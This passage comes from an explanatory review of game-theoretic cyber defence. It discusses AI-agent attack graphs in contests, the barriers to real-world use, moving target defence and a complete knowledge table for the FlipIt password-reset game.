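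In contests where teams attack and defend at the same time, a team whose attacking and defending agents shared one graph won 52 percent of its matches against unguided agents and lost 29 percent. Against a team whose agents had separate guidance, it won 55 percent and lost 15 percent.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' system needs much less knowledge than most models. The game is zero-sum, so nobody has to estimate the attacker's payoffs separately. The graph comes from the AI agent's own log, and 70 to 90 percent of its nodes match those that human experts would draw. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues assume that the attacker takes two steps on average between inspections. They also replace the probability that each step succeeds with a score based on the number of messages, the amount of text and the money the agent used to take that step. This score measures one agent's effort on one occasion,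 and a human intruder might find the same step much easier or harder.

The paper also describes the score inconsistently, with a high score meaning more effort in one place and less in another. According to its formulas, work that takes longer lowers the score, so a high score means an easy step. A defender who read it the other way round would protect the wrong parts of the network.

This is a real use of equilibria in cybersecurity, but it was limited to tests and contests, and the clearest gains were for an attacker. It only slightly weakens the claim that companies don't use equilibria to defend their networks.

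Even if unstated or unrealistic knowledge assumptions limit practical use, they may not be the main obstacle. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) names two others: some professionals distrust any defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance, and security staff are in short supply. Zhu thinks that strategic models are often too abstract to guide defenders in real time, while network-monitoring software has too little strategic context. Chatterjee and colleagues add that the algorithms don't scale well.

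Collins and colleagues describe a similar problem. A typical model of moving target defence might give a strategy of running configuration A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, but not how often to switch. A defender could follow this strategy by switching every hour or every month, with very different results. Even a defender who knew everything about the attacker could not learn from the model how often to switch.

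### A complete knowledge statement for FlipIt

Collins and colleagues propose that every paper state which of their twelve elements of a game each player knows. The table lists this for the basic version of FlipIt, in which neither player learns anything from its own moves.

| Element | In FlipIt | Defender knows | Attacker knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible player sets (𝒩) | Only one | Yes | Yes |
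| Possible action sets (𝒜) | Only one for each player | Yes | Yes |
| Possible utility functions (𝒰) | Only one for each player | Yes | Yes |
| Player set (N) | One defender, one attacker | Yes | Yes |
| Action set (A) | Move or don't move | Yes | Yes |
| Utility functions (U) | Share of time in control, minus move costs | Both move costs | Both move costs |
| Times (T) | Any time from the start | Yes | Yes |
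| Order of play (R) | Either player can move at any time | Yes | Yes |
| Possible states (S) | Defender in control or attacker in control | Yes | Yes |
| Current action (a) | Whether the other player is moving now | No | No |
| Current state (s) | Who is in control now | Only at the start and when it moves | Only at the start and when it moves |
| History (h) | The times of all past moves | Only its own moves | Only its own moves |

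A company protecting a password would struggle to meet some of the assumptions in the table. It can estimate the cost of its own password resets and knows what a reset does. But it would have trouble confirming that there is exactly one attacker, and more trouble estimating the attacker's move cost relative to the value of control.

The list should also have a row for what each player knows about the other's strategy. If a move costs the defender 1 and the defender knows that the attacker moves every 4.5 days, it can work out, without knowing the attacker's cost, that it should move every three days. The row would also show whether the attacker knows the defender's average rate, because a defender that wants to drive the attacker out needs the attacker to know it.

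Changing one cell can also reverse the advice. If the attacker knows when the defender last moved, regular resets every three days produce a loss instead of a gain. A paper that defined the game only by its players, actions and utility functions would look the same in both cases.

The table shows where to record uncertainty about the attacker's cost, though it doesn't make that cost easier to find out. Suppose the company's own cost is 1 and it knows only that the attacker's cost is between 1 and 3. The row for possible utility functions then contains a range instead of a single pair. If attackers can learn the company's average rate but not its timing, resetting the password slightly more often than every two days drives out every attacker in that range and gives the company a benefit of almost 0.5. If the company knew that the attacker's cost was 3, it could drive the attacker out by resetting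 slightly more often than every six days, for a benefit of about 0.83. Not knowing the attacker's cost therefore reduces the company's benefit by at most about 0.33.
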